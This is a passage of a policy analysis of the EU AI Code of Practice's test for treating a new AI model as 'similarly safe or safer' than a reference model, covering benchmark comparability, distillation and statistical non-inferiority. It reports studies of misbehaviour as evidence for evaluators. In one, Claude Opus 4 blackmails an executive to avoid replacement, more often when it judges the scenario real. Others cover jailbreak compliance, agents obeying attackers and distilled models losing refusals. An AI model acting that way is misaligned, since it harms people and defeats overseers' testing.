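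The template leaves the safety margin to the company's general rules on accepting risk. A company that intends to use the test should set a more specific margin before it sees the results. For example, it could write that the December model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for cyber offence only if it solves at least five fewer tasks than the January model on a named set of exercises, with the same tools and time, and with refusals switched off in both. It could also name who decides, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch. METR itself states in the November version that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

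### From "derived" models to similar ones

The test grew out of an idea about models derived from other models. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025, required Signatories to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing a risk. The counterpart of a safe originator model was a "safely derived model".

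An earlier template, which METR wrote for that draft, shows how a company might have used the idea. Under the template, a company that makes minor modifications to a model it has already assessed may skip some or all of the assessment if the reasons for accepting the original's risk clearly apply to the modified model. METR gave safely derived models as an example.

In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft, Hugging Face welcomed the attempt to avoid "duplication of effort for derived models". Hugging Face hosts many open AI models, and many of these are modified versions of others, so its interest in the point is understandable. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected more generally to provisions that would use up limited resources for risk management without clear added value. Gaia Marcus, the director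 of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, defended the Code's focus on the underlying models, comparing it to setting safety standards for car engines instead of certifying every car built with the same engine.

Her comparison was about applications built on AI models, but it also helps to explain what changed in the final text. A derived model has the same engine with a few adjustments. Under the final text, the new model may have a completely different engine if it does no worse in the tests and the company knows of no difference that makes it more dangerous. This makes it possible, at least in principle, to use another company's model as the reference. It also weakens the argument, because a shared origin is a reason to expect two models to behave alike, and separately trained models don't have a shared origin.

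The drafters' general reasons are clear from the third draft's principle of proportionality, under which a measure should not impose an excessive burden for what it achieves, and should be stricter for higher risks and for uncertain risks of severe harm. The final recitals keep this principle. But the chairs' statement on the final chapter, published by the Future of Life Institute, doesn't explain why similarity replaced descent as the test.

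One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the drafters saw less need for a rule for derived models. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its November template, treat anything a provider develops further from the same large pre-training run as the same model. A company that fine-tunes its January model therefore still has the same model, and the Code already lets it reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. It needs a separate test mainly for models from a new pre-training run.

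### Use and guidance so far

It is unclear whether any provider has relied on the test, whether the AI Office has interpreted it, or how companies and civil society groups received the final wording. It would be hard for outsiders to tell if a provider had relied on the test, because the justification goes into the Model Report, and a provider that qualifies may not have to publish even a summary of that report.

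The chairs wanted the AI Office to give continuing guidance on complying with the Code as the technology develops. For this test, the most useful guidance would clarify whether a model that has used the exemptions can later serve as a reference model, and whether a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer for one risk may go without a published summary for all risks.

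## Which models could serve as the reference

For most companies, only their own models could clearly serve as safe reference models. A rival's closed model almost certainly couldn't, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, could only in narrow circumstances. These limits follow from the three conditions in Appendix 2, which concern the model's release date or assessment, the company's visibility into it, and any other evidence that its risk is unacceptable.

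### The company's own earlier model

A company's own model meets the visibility condition automatically, and the company knows whether it has assessed and reported on the model. Only evidence that has emerged since the release remains open to dispute.

How much that evidence matters can depend on the risk. OpenAI developed GPT-6 Astra and has signed the Code, so the AI Office should have a Model Report on it. But the model sometimes attacked mock open-source projects in AISI's simulations. If OpenAI wanted to use Astra as its reference for loss of control, it would have to explain why that result doesn't make the risk unacceptable, perhaps by showing that its safeguards stop such attacks in real use. The simulations are hardly relevant to harmful manipulation, so Astra would be much easier to defend as a reference for that risk.

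A company that made its earlier model by retraining someone else's open-weight model has a weaker case for using it as the reference, because it developed only the last stage and knows no more about the earlier stages than anyone else who downloaded the original. The Code doesn't settle whether such a model counts as "developed by the Signatory itself", so the company should be ready to show what it knows about the model.

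### A rival's model behind an interface

Suppose a company wants to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference but can access it only as a paying customer. The company can't see Anthropic's Model Report, but a few months after the launch it can reasonably infer that the AI Office has one, because Anthropic is a Signatory. It couldn't infer this about a model from Meta, which hasn't signed.

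The main obstacle is the company's limited visibility into the other provider's model. The Code doesn't presume visibility, because the company doesn't have the model's parameters, and the company can learn little about the architecture through an interface. It can test the safeguards from outside, but it can't easily tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

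Government testers get better access than customers do. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Opus 4.8 with the filters around it switched off. The model scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, where models try to build working attacks from known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. A customer would probably record a lower score, because the filters would block some of the work.

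That error is on the safe side, because a reference that looks weaker than it is gives the new model a lower score to stay under. The dangerous mistake would be to compare CAISI's 38.1% with the score of the company's own model running behind its filters.

A company that tests a competitor's model may not be testing the normal product. In September 2026, US security agencies advised AI companies to quietly worsen their answers to accounts they suspect of copying a model. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that such accounts are hard to distinguish from those used to run benchmarks. A company that sends a rival's model thousands of test questions could therefore get deliberately poor answers without knowing it.

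If Anthropic licensed a model's parameters to a partner and handed over everything else needed for a full assessment, the partner could use that model as a reference. Without such an arrangement, a rival's closed model very likely fails the visibility requirement, though the Code doesn't rule out other ways for a company to show that it knows enough about the model.

### An open-weight model with undisclosed training data

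Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, without its training data. Anyone with enough computing power can examine the model's architecture, run any test on it and retrain it to remove its refusals.

The training data may not be necessary. The Code doesn't include it in the list of characteristics a company must have visibility into. But the Code presumes visibility only if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment. In the chapter's text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that includes "relevant training data" for the evaluators, where appropriate. A company without the data therefore gets no presumption, but it can still reasonably argue that it knows enough about the model.

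The data matters most because it may contain the answers to public benchmarks. If it does, the reference's scores are too high, and the new model can too easily stay below them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished software benchmark. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems (75.3% against 87.1%), and 19 points behind on CAISI's private benchmark (41.7% against 60.7%).

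The private benchmark is also harder, which leaves more room for strong models to pull ahead, so contamination isn't the only possible explanation. But the pattern recurs with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. By its developer's figures, it was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI, whose tests included unpublished ones, rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. A company that uses an open-weight reference should therefore run the comparison on tests that can't have been in the reference's training data.

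A bigger problem with GLM-5.2 is that it came out after July 2025, so it needs a full assessment and a Model Report. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai may have done this work privately, but a competitor has no reason to assume that it did.

The Code doesn't specify who must have completed the assessment, so it doesn't expressly stop the competitor from assessing GLM-5.2 itself. But a Model Report is a Signatory's report on its own model, and fully assessing someone else's model would cost about as much as assessing the new one, which is the expense the competitor was trying to avoid. The first condition therefore rules out a recent model whose developer works outside the Code, however open the model is.

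### Models from before 10 July 2025

An older model meets the first condition by its release date alone. The experts who chaired the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025. All three met the cutoff date, which some other models missed by days.

| Model | Release | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|
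| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025, after a preview | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Late on 9 July 2025, California time | Probably, by a few hours |
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | No |
| ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | No |

METR's template uses three models as a warning for biological risk. Only Claude Opus 4 is old enough to qualify by date, and the other two would need a full assessment.

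The relevant market is the EU's, and it is debatable whether Llama 4 was placed on it. Meta released the model in April 2025 under a licence that excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, although they could still use products built on it.

Meeting the date condition doesn't give other providers visibility into a model, so in practice only OpenAI can use o3 as a reference, only Anthropic can use Claude Opus 4, and so on. These references could still be useful to those providers, since a small, cheap model built in late 2026 may well be no stronger than o3.

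DeepSeek R1-0528 looks more promising for everyone else, because its parameters are public. But NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, found that it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. These results probably aren't reasonable grounds by themselves to think its risk unacceptable, because weak safeguards matter little if a model can't do much harm. A company would have to test the model properly to show that its abilities were low enough for the risk to be acceptable.

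R1-0528 may also be too small to serve as a reference if the Code is read literally. The Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. DeepSeek reports that the base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word pieces. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the Act's threshold. Excluding R1-0528 would be odd, since a weaker reference sets a stricter standard, and the AI Office might well ignore the literal reading.

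### A model trained on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But it accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

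On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. According to SecureWorld's account of their advisory, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on outputs of Claude Fable 5, and Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies' claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns is an inference, but they specified which company allegedly copied which model.

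A student model can be more dangerous than the teacher it learned from, because it can pick up the teacher's abilities and safeguards in very different proportions. The teacher's risk is therefore a poor upper limit for the student's. If the teacher is a rival's closed model, the student's developer also can't see enough of it to establish that limit.

CAISI's tests allow a rough comparison of abilities. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, about half the scores of the two models it was allegedly distilled from, Opus 4.8 (38.1%) and GPT-5.5 (40.7%). In the 41 tasks reported in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

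The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general benchmarks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so answers to them would be scarce in any training set made from Claude's outputs. This is plausible but untested, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking ability. Either way, general benchmarks would overstate Kimi K3's hacking ability. That would be harmless if Kimi K3 were the new model, but if it were the reference, a more dangerous model could pass because its benchmark scores were similar.

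Distillation seems to preserve safeguards less well than abilities. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. These results can't show that distillation was the cause, because a developer also chooses how much safety training to add.

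Controlled experiments are better evidence on that point, although they use much smaller models. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a general model, LLaMA-3 8B (the student), on the answers of a medical model, Meditron-7B (the teacher), without adding any safety training. They then sent 50 harmful medical requests to each model. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 33 and the student to 43, whereas LLaMA-3 had given only 23 before the training. An automated classifier judged the answers, and a teacher that fails on two thirds of the requests is a weak standard, but it is worrying that the student became less safe than both the teacher and the original LLaMA-3.

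*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation, even on harmless tasks, made student models from several families more useful but also more willing to help with harmful requests. All of these experiments trained only a small set of added parameters, so training all the parameters could have a larger or smaller effect.

Other results are more mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. Under one type of attack, the distilled models leaked private information about half as often (49.7% against 96.5%), but on harmless prompts they gave stereotyped answers about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). In *DART* (2026), the student learned to reason like its teacher without picking up the unstated constraints that had kept the teacher's answers safe.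 The researchers then checked and repaired the student's answers, and the final model was more accurate and less toxic than the one they had started with. Distillation therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe, but a developer has to check whether it has.

The benchmark condition in Appendix 2 wouldn't reveal this damage, because it covers only capabilities. A student with half its teacher's hacking ability and none of its refusals would pass. The condition on known differences in safeguards should stop such a model, together with the Code's separate duty to test how well safeguards work. A company that distils its own assessed model is in a good position, since it has full visibility into the teacher and the student will usually be weaker, but it can't assume that the student has inherited the refusals.

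### Equal scores behind a filter and as open weights

Suppose two models have the same scores, but one runs behind filters on its developer's servers and the other is a new model that anyone can download. The filtered model can't serve as the reference for the new one on cyber offence or biological weapons, unless both are too weak for the difference to matter. This is among the clearest of the six cases. Whoever downloads a model can run it without filters and retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall it later. The Code lists both the release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk, so the new model's developer can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the difference.

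OpenAI made this comparison when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's own o3 would have met the conditions on date and visibility. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), researchers retrained gpt-oss to make it as capable of harm as they could, then compared it with o3. This is the right way to test an open-weight model, because attackers can do the same retraining. The retraining made gpt-oss more capable, especially in biology, but on average it remained less capable than o3.

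That would probably not have been enough under Appendix 2 for biological weapons. An average score below o3's doesn't satisfy a condition that applies to every score, and the researchers thought the release "may contribute net-new biorisk capabilities", even though it wouldn't advance the frontier much. The case for cyber offence was stronger, since every model they evaluated was well below the level OpenAI classed as high.

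Moonshot's informal rule has the same problem. The company removed hacking-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). But closed models set that frontier, and most people can use them only through filters. An open model slightly less capable than those closed models would comply with Moonshot's rule and still give attackers far more capability than any earlier open model had.

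The comparison is easy when the reference is an open-weight model with an acceptable risk and the new model has the same scores and added filters. The new model should pass, provided that nothing else about it is more dangerous, because the filters can only reduce the risk.

### Chains of comparison

A company might qualify model B by comparing it with model A, and then want to qualify model C by comparing it with B. On the likelier reading of the Code, the company must first complete any parts of B's assessment that it skipped. The glossary adds a little support for this reading, since it lists safe reference models and "similarly safe or safer models" separately. If the company gave B the full assessment anyway, comparing C with B is as good as any other comparison.

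Small increases in capability can add up if a company compares each new model only with the one before. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, with an uncertainty of about 2.9 points, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. If a company treated increases of up to 2.9 points as negligible, its models could go from the first score to the second in ten comparisons, which would take less than two years at one release every two months. If the company instead tolerated a 10% increase in risk at each step, the tenth model would be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

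Published error bars may also understate how large a negligible difference between scores can be. CAISI reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in early July, with an uncertainty of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, its joint assessment with AISI reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark, presumably because something about the set-up had changed.

A wide safety margin could prevent the drift, because scores would fall along the chain if every new model had to score well below its reference. But a company that wants to release a slightly better model each time has an incentive to keep the margin small.

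Chains would also slow the response to an incident. Say A loses its status as a reference in January after a serious attack. The company has until July to find another reference for B or complete B's assessment. If the assessment shows in July that B's risk is unacceptable, B stops being a valid reference for C, and the company has until the following January to deal with C. (It ought to act sooner, because an attack using A may already be a reason to doubt the other two.)

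### Medical devices cleared by comparison

US regulators have decades of experience with chains like these. Under a 1976 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear many medical devices through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The first predicates were devices already on sale when the law took effect, much as the Code accepts AI models from before 10 July 2025. A device cleared through this route can then become the predicate for the next one.

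The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. In its 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, the institute's committee concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness. It only establishes that a device is similar to an earlier one, and nobody had systematically assessed the devices at the start of this chain of comparisons. The committee thought that adjustments could not fix this while equivalence remained the standard. It recommended a new system, but the FDA kept the existing one. The committee did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe.

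Twelve years later, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, a study by Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, examined faulty predicates. It started from 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for faults that could cause serious injury or death. The researchers identified the predicates of 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had relied on a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

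Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one successor with a Class I recall. Devices that relied on a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). An inherited design flaw or a manufacturer's poor quality control would produce the same pattern, and a regulator would want to catch both, but this means the result doesn't prove that the comparison was at fault.

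Under the Code, an AI model can no longer serve as a reference once there are reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The 510(k) route is less strict, since a manufacturer's own recall doesn't generally stop a device from serving as a predicate. But the Code is looser about who decides, because a Signatory applies Appendix 2 to its own model, whereas the FDA has to clear a device before it goes on sale.

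A hip implant has one purpose, and engineers can often explain why two similar implants should wear in similar ways. Two AI models with the same scores may work very differently inside, and nobody can list everything people will do with them. Some people also look for ways to use AI models to harm the public, which isn't a concern with hip implants. In these respects, comparison is probably less safe for AI models than the record of the 510(k) route suggests. But a company can run two AI models through the same thousand tests in an afternoon, which no implant manufacturer can do with patients. The Code also still requires the company to evaluate the new model, so a bad reference is more likely to be noticed.

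### What railways require of a reference system

EU railway law sets stricter conditions. Under Regulation 402/2013, a railway company that makes a significant change, such as installing a new signalling system, can show that a hazard is acceptable by comparing the system with a "reference system". The reference's safety must have proved acceptable in use, and it must still qualify for approval in the country concerned. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. If the two systems differ, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe or add safety measures. An independent body checks how the company assessed the risk.

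These rules would make several of the hard cases easy. A filtered model and an open-weight model don't operate under similar conditions, so neither could be the reference for the other. A model wouldn't qualify merely because it was released before a certain date. A chain of references could continue only as long as each one would still be approved on its own merits, which would limit how far the chain could drift.

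An AI model is harder to prove in use than railway equipment, which often stays in service for decades under conditions that change slowly. A model may have a successor within months, and in that time its users connect it to new tools and attackers find new ways around its safeguards. A year without incidents is also weaker evidence about a risk such as a biological attack, which might not happen in most years even if the model made it much more likely. If the Code required a year of wide use without serious incidents, the newest eligible references in December 2026 would be models from late 2025. That would rule out the comparison for nearly every frontier model, but a company could still use it for a small model that is clearly weaker than an eligible reference.

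## Comparing test scores from different companies

Two published scores measure the same thing only if both companies tested their models in nearly the same way. Suppose a company's new model solves 60% of a public set of hacking exercises, and a rival's system card reports 60% for a model released last year. Equal scores are roughly what the Code's benchmark condition requires, but the rival may have given its model better tools, more time or several tries. Any of these can change a score by more than the few points on which the comparison depends.

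### What has to match

A rival company may have tested a different version of its model from the one it sells. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version, wrote that the public one "is a different model" and ran with less computing power, according to BusinessGhana. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used better supporting software, more computing time, or an older set of 180 problems instead of 290. It isn't clear how much of the 15-point gap came from the difference between versions.

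Safeguards can completely change a model's test results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model, all with the same underlying parameters. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, asked the variants to get around the screening software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biology filters off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, again with the filters off. A variant without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task. A result labelled only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore come from a variant that refused every request or from one that showed a high level of skill.

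Agents' scores also depend on their scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompts usually matter less on simple question-and-answer tests, but not always. CAISI ran its maths tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The interface used to connect to the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference that the developer MiniMax reported between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers.

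In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings that differed only in computing resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, for instance by installing large software packages that would have exhausted the memory under tighter limits. A model that writes lean code gains less from extra resources, so the limits can affect which of two models scores higher. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

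Time limits have a similar effect, as the slow successes on AISI's hardened network showed. Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets and how the evaluator counts them. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, cites an older result in which an agent using GPT-4o completed over 60% of tau-bench tasks in a single run, but fewer than 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Requiring success every time is sensible for customer service, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model had a 60% chance on each independent try, it would succeed at least once in eight tries 99.9% of the time and all eight times only 1.7% of the time, and a company could honestly publish any of these three figures.

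Evaluators also grade refusals differently. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it evaluated what GPT-6 Astra can do. If a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and refuses the other 20, OpenAI's rule gives it 70%, SecureBio's gives it 62.5%, and a rule that treats refusals as failures gives it 50%. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible because it errs towards overestimating a capability rather than missing it. That is cautious when the rule is applied to the new model, but applying it to the reference model raises the score that the new model is compared against, which lets a more dangerous model pass.

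A benchmark's answer key may be wrong. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 40% for the hardest tier. It therefore rescales the old scores, so that a raw score of 40% on the easier tiers becomes about 70%. A company that compares a rival's score on the first version with its own on the corrected version is comparing results from two different tests.

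Leaked test questions can also raise a score, which may be why GLM-5.2 did relatively better on public programming problems than on CAISI's unpublished ones. CAISI found a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on the unpublished PortBench. An agent with internet access can also find a public test's answers during the test, which Epoch AI counts as cheating.

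Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model concluded, so the experiment can't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. But if the effect is close to this large, a company with realistic tests will report more misbehaviour than one with crude tests, even if their models are equally inclined to misbehave.

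### Testing several companies' models under the same conditions

An outside organisation can remove most of these differences by testing all the models itself. CAISI did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and three US models. It used nine benchmarks from five fields and committed to them in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that gave a particular result. It ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced the developer's score on one benchmark to rule out set-up errors. For tasks that involved tools, it used the same agent software throughout and controlled how much text each model could read and write.

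| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset | 32% |
| Unpublished software test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| Public software test (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
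| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model had scored roughly level with Opus 4.6. The table shows how both impressions could arise. The two models are almost equal on the science questions, and DeepSeek's is ahead in maths but 14 to 17 points behind on the first three tests.

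CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine the results. The method gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The uncertainties are 28 points for DeepSeek's model and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the test doesn't clearly separate those two.

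A single ability score is convenient for ranking models, but it is unsuitable for judging a specific systemic risk because strength in maths can hide weakness in hacking, or the reverse. For its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber capabilities, which is more useful for judging cyber risk.

Testing models under the same conditions doesn't guarantee that every model shows its full ability. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but thinks that measuring the most a model can do requires leading commercial products such as Claude Code. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the US models still had their trained refusals, which could have lowered some of their capability scores even with the external filters off. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold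 and budgets. A company can therefore use CAISI's figures to compare the models in the table, but it can't add its own model using scores from its own tests.

Large gaps between scores are much easier to interpret than small ones. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American test in July 2026, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Even if the test conditions had differed, no plausible change of prompt or computing resources would explain a gap of 44 points. To interpret a gap of 3 points, the company would have to match almost all the test conditions.

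The supply of such tests may be shrinking. CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and its staff report to the White House, an arrangement that has raised concerns about its independence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The EU is building some capacity of its own. In February 2026 the AI Office chose a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and SecureBio will develop the consortium's biological evaluations, according to SecureBio (2026). If the AI Office ran the same evaluations on every provider's model, it would depend less on what providers choose to report.

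### Biological risk and the case for a standard format

Evaluations of biological risk are especially hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (GovAI, October 2026) finds that providers use different methods, baselines and report formats. GovAI, a research organisation in the same consortium, attributes these differences to the discretion that the current rules give providers.

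A baseline is the condition a study compares the model's help with. Suppose novices plan a laboratory procedure correctly 10% of the time with no help, 20% of the time with a search engine and 30% of the time with an AI model. A company that uses no help as its baseline can report that its model triples the success rate. Another company with identical data that uses the search engine as its baseline can report a 50% increase. Both figures are correct, but someone who reads only those figures would think the first company's model is far more dangerous.

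Many biology tests involve no novices. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, against 21.6% for the expert baseline. The test measures whether a model can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, so a company can't use the score to calculate how much the model would increase novices' success.

GovAI also found that evaluations mostly cover the standard public release and less consistently cover trusted access programmes, which give selected customers a model with fewer restrictions. In SecureBio's tests, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused only 2.1% of requests had its biology filters off, and SecureBio warns that developers may disable such filters for trusted customers. The public version refused every request, so a rival that knew only about that version would not have learned of this weakness.

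One priority among GovAI's nine recommendations is a standardised format for reporting biological uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model's help than without it. To allow comparisons, the format would have to include each group's success rate, the number of people in it and the help they had. A reader could then calculate the increase from either baseline. The report should also include the model's version and the state of its safeguards. A shared format wouldn't make a two-hour exercise comparable with a two-week one, but it would let readers see the difference.

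GovAI's other priorities include reports on how well safeguards withstand biological misuse, which are currently no easier to compare than test scores. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Providers could adopt most of GovAI's recommendations voluntarily, but some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

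### Testing whether a model is no more capable

Even under identical conditions, chance affects the scores. An ordinary significance test is a poor way for a company to show that its model is no more capable than the reference, because the fewer questions the company asks, the more easily its model passes. Suppose the reference solves 60% of 200 questions and the new model solves 66%. Two equally capable models would produce a gap at least this large in the new model's favour about one time in nine, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The company might then call the models equal, even though the new one may be more capable.

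Reassuring results about published scores call for the same caution. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores with its own measurements and found no significant difference for any of the top models it examined, which makes gross exaggeration unlikely. But the benchmark has only 198 questions. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on a single model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison could therefore easily miss a real difference of a few points.

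A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the company. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't worse than the standard one by more than a stated margin. For an AI model, "worse" means more capable of harm. The company fixes the margin before the test, say at 3 percentage points, and assumes at the start that the new model exceeds the reference by at least that much. It then calculates an upper bound on the true difference, using a method whose bound is too low only 5% of the time. The model passes if the bound is below 3 points.

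For two models that each solve 60% of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 4.9 points. Multiplying by 1.645, the value for a one-sided 95% bound, gives 8.1 points. The observed difference is zero, but the new model could be about 8 points more capable, so it fails, although it would have passed a simple comparison of the two scores.

The company can lower the bound by asking more questions. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two models really are equal (a power of 80%), it needs this many questions per model:

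n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 3,300

The required number depends heavily on how much weaker the new model really is. The figures below are for a 3-point margin and a reference model with a true success rate of 60%.

| True success rate of the new model | Design | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Results not matched by question | About 3,300 |
| 60% | Same questions, results correlated at 0.5 | About 1,650 |
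| 55% | Results not matched by question | About 470 |
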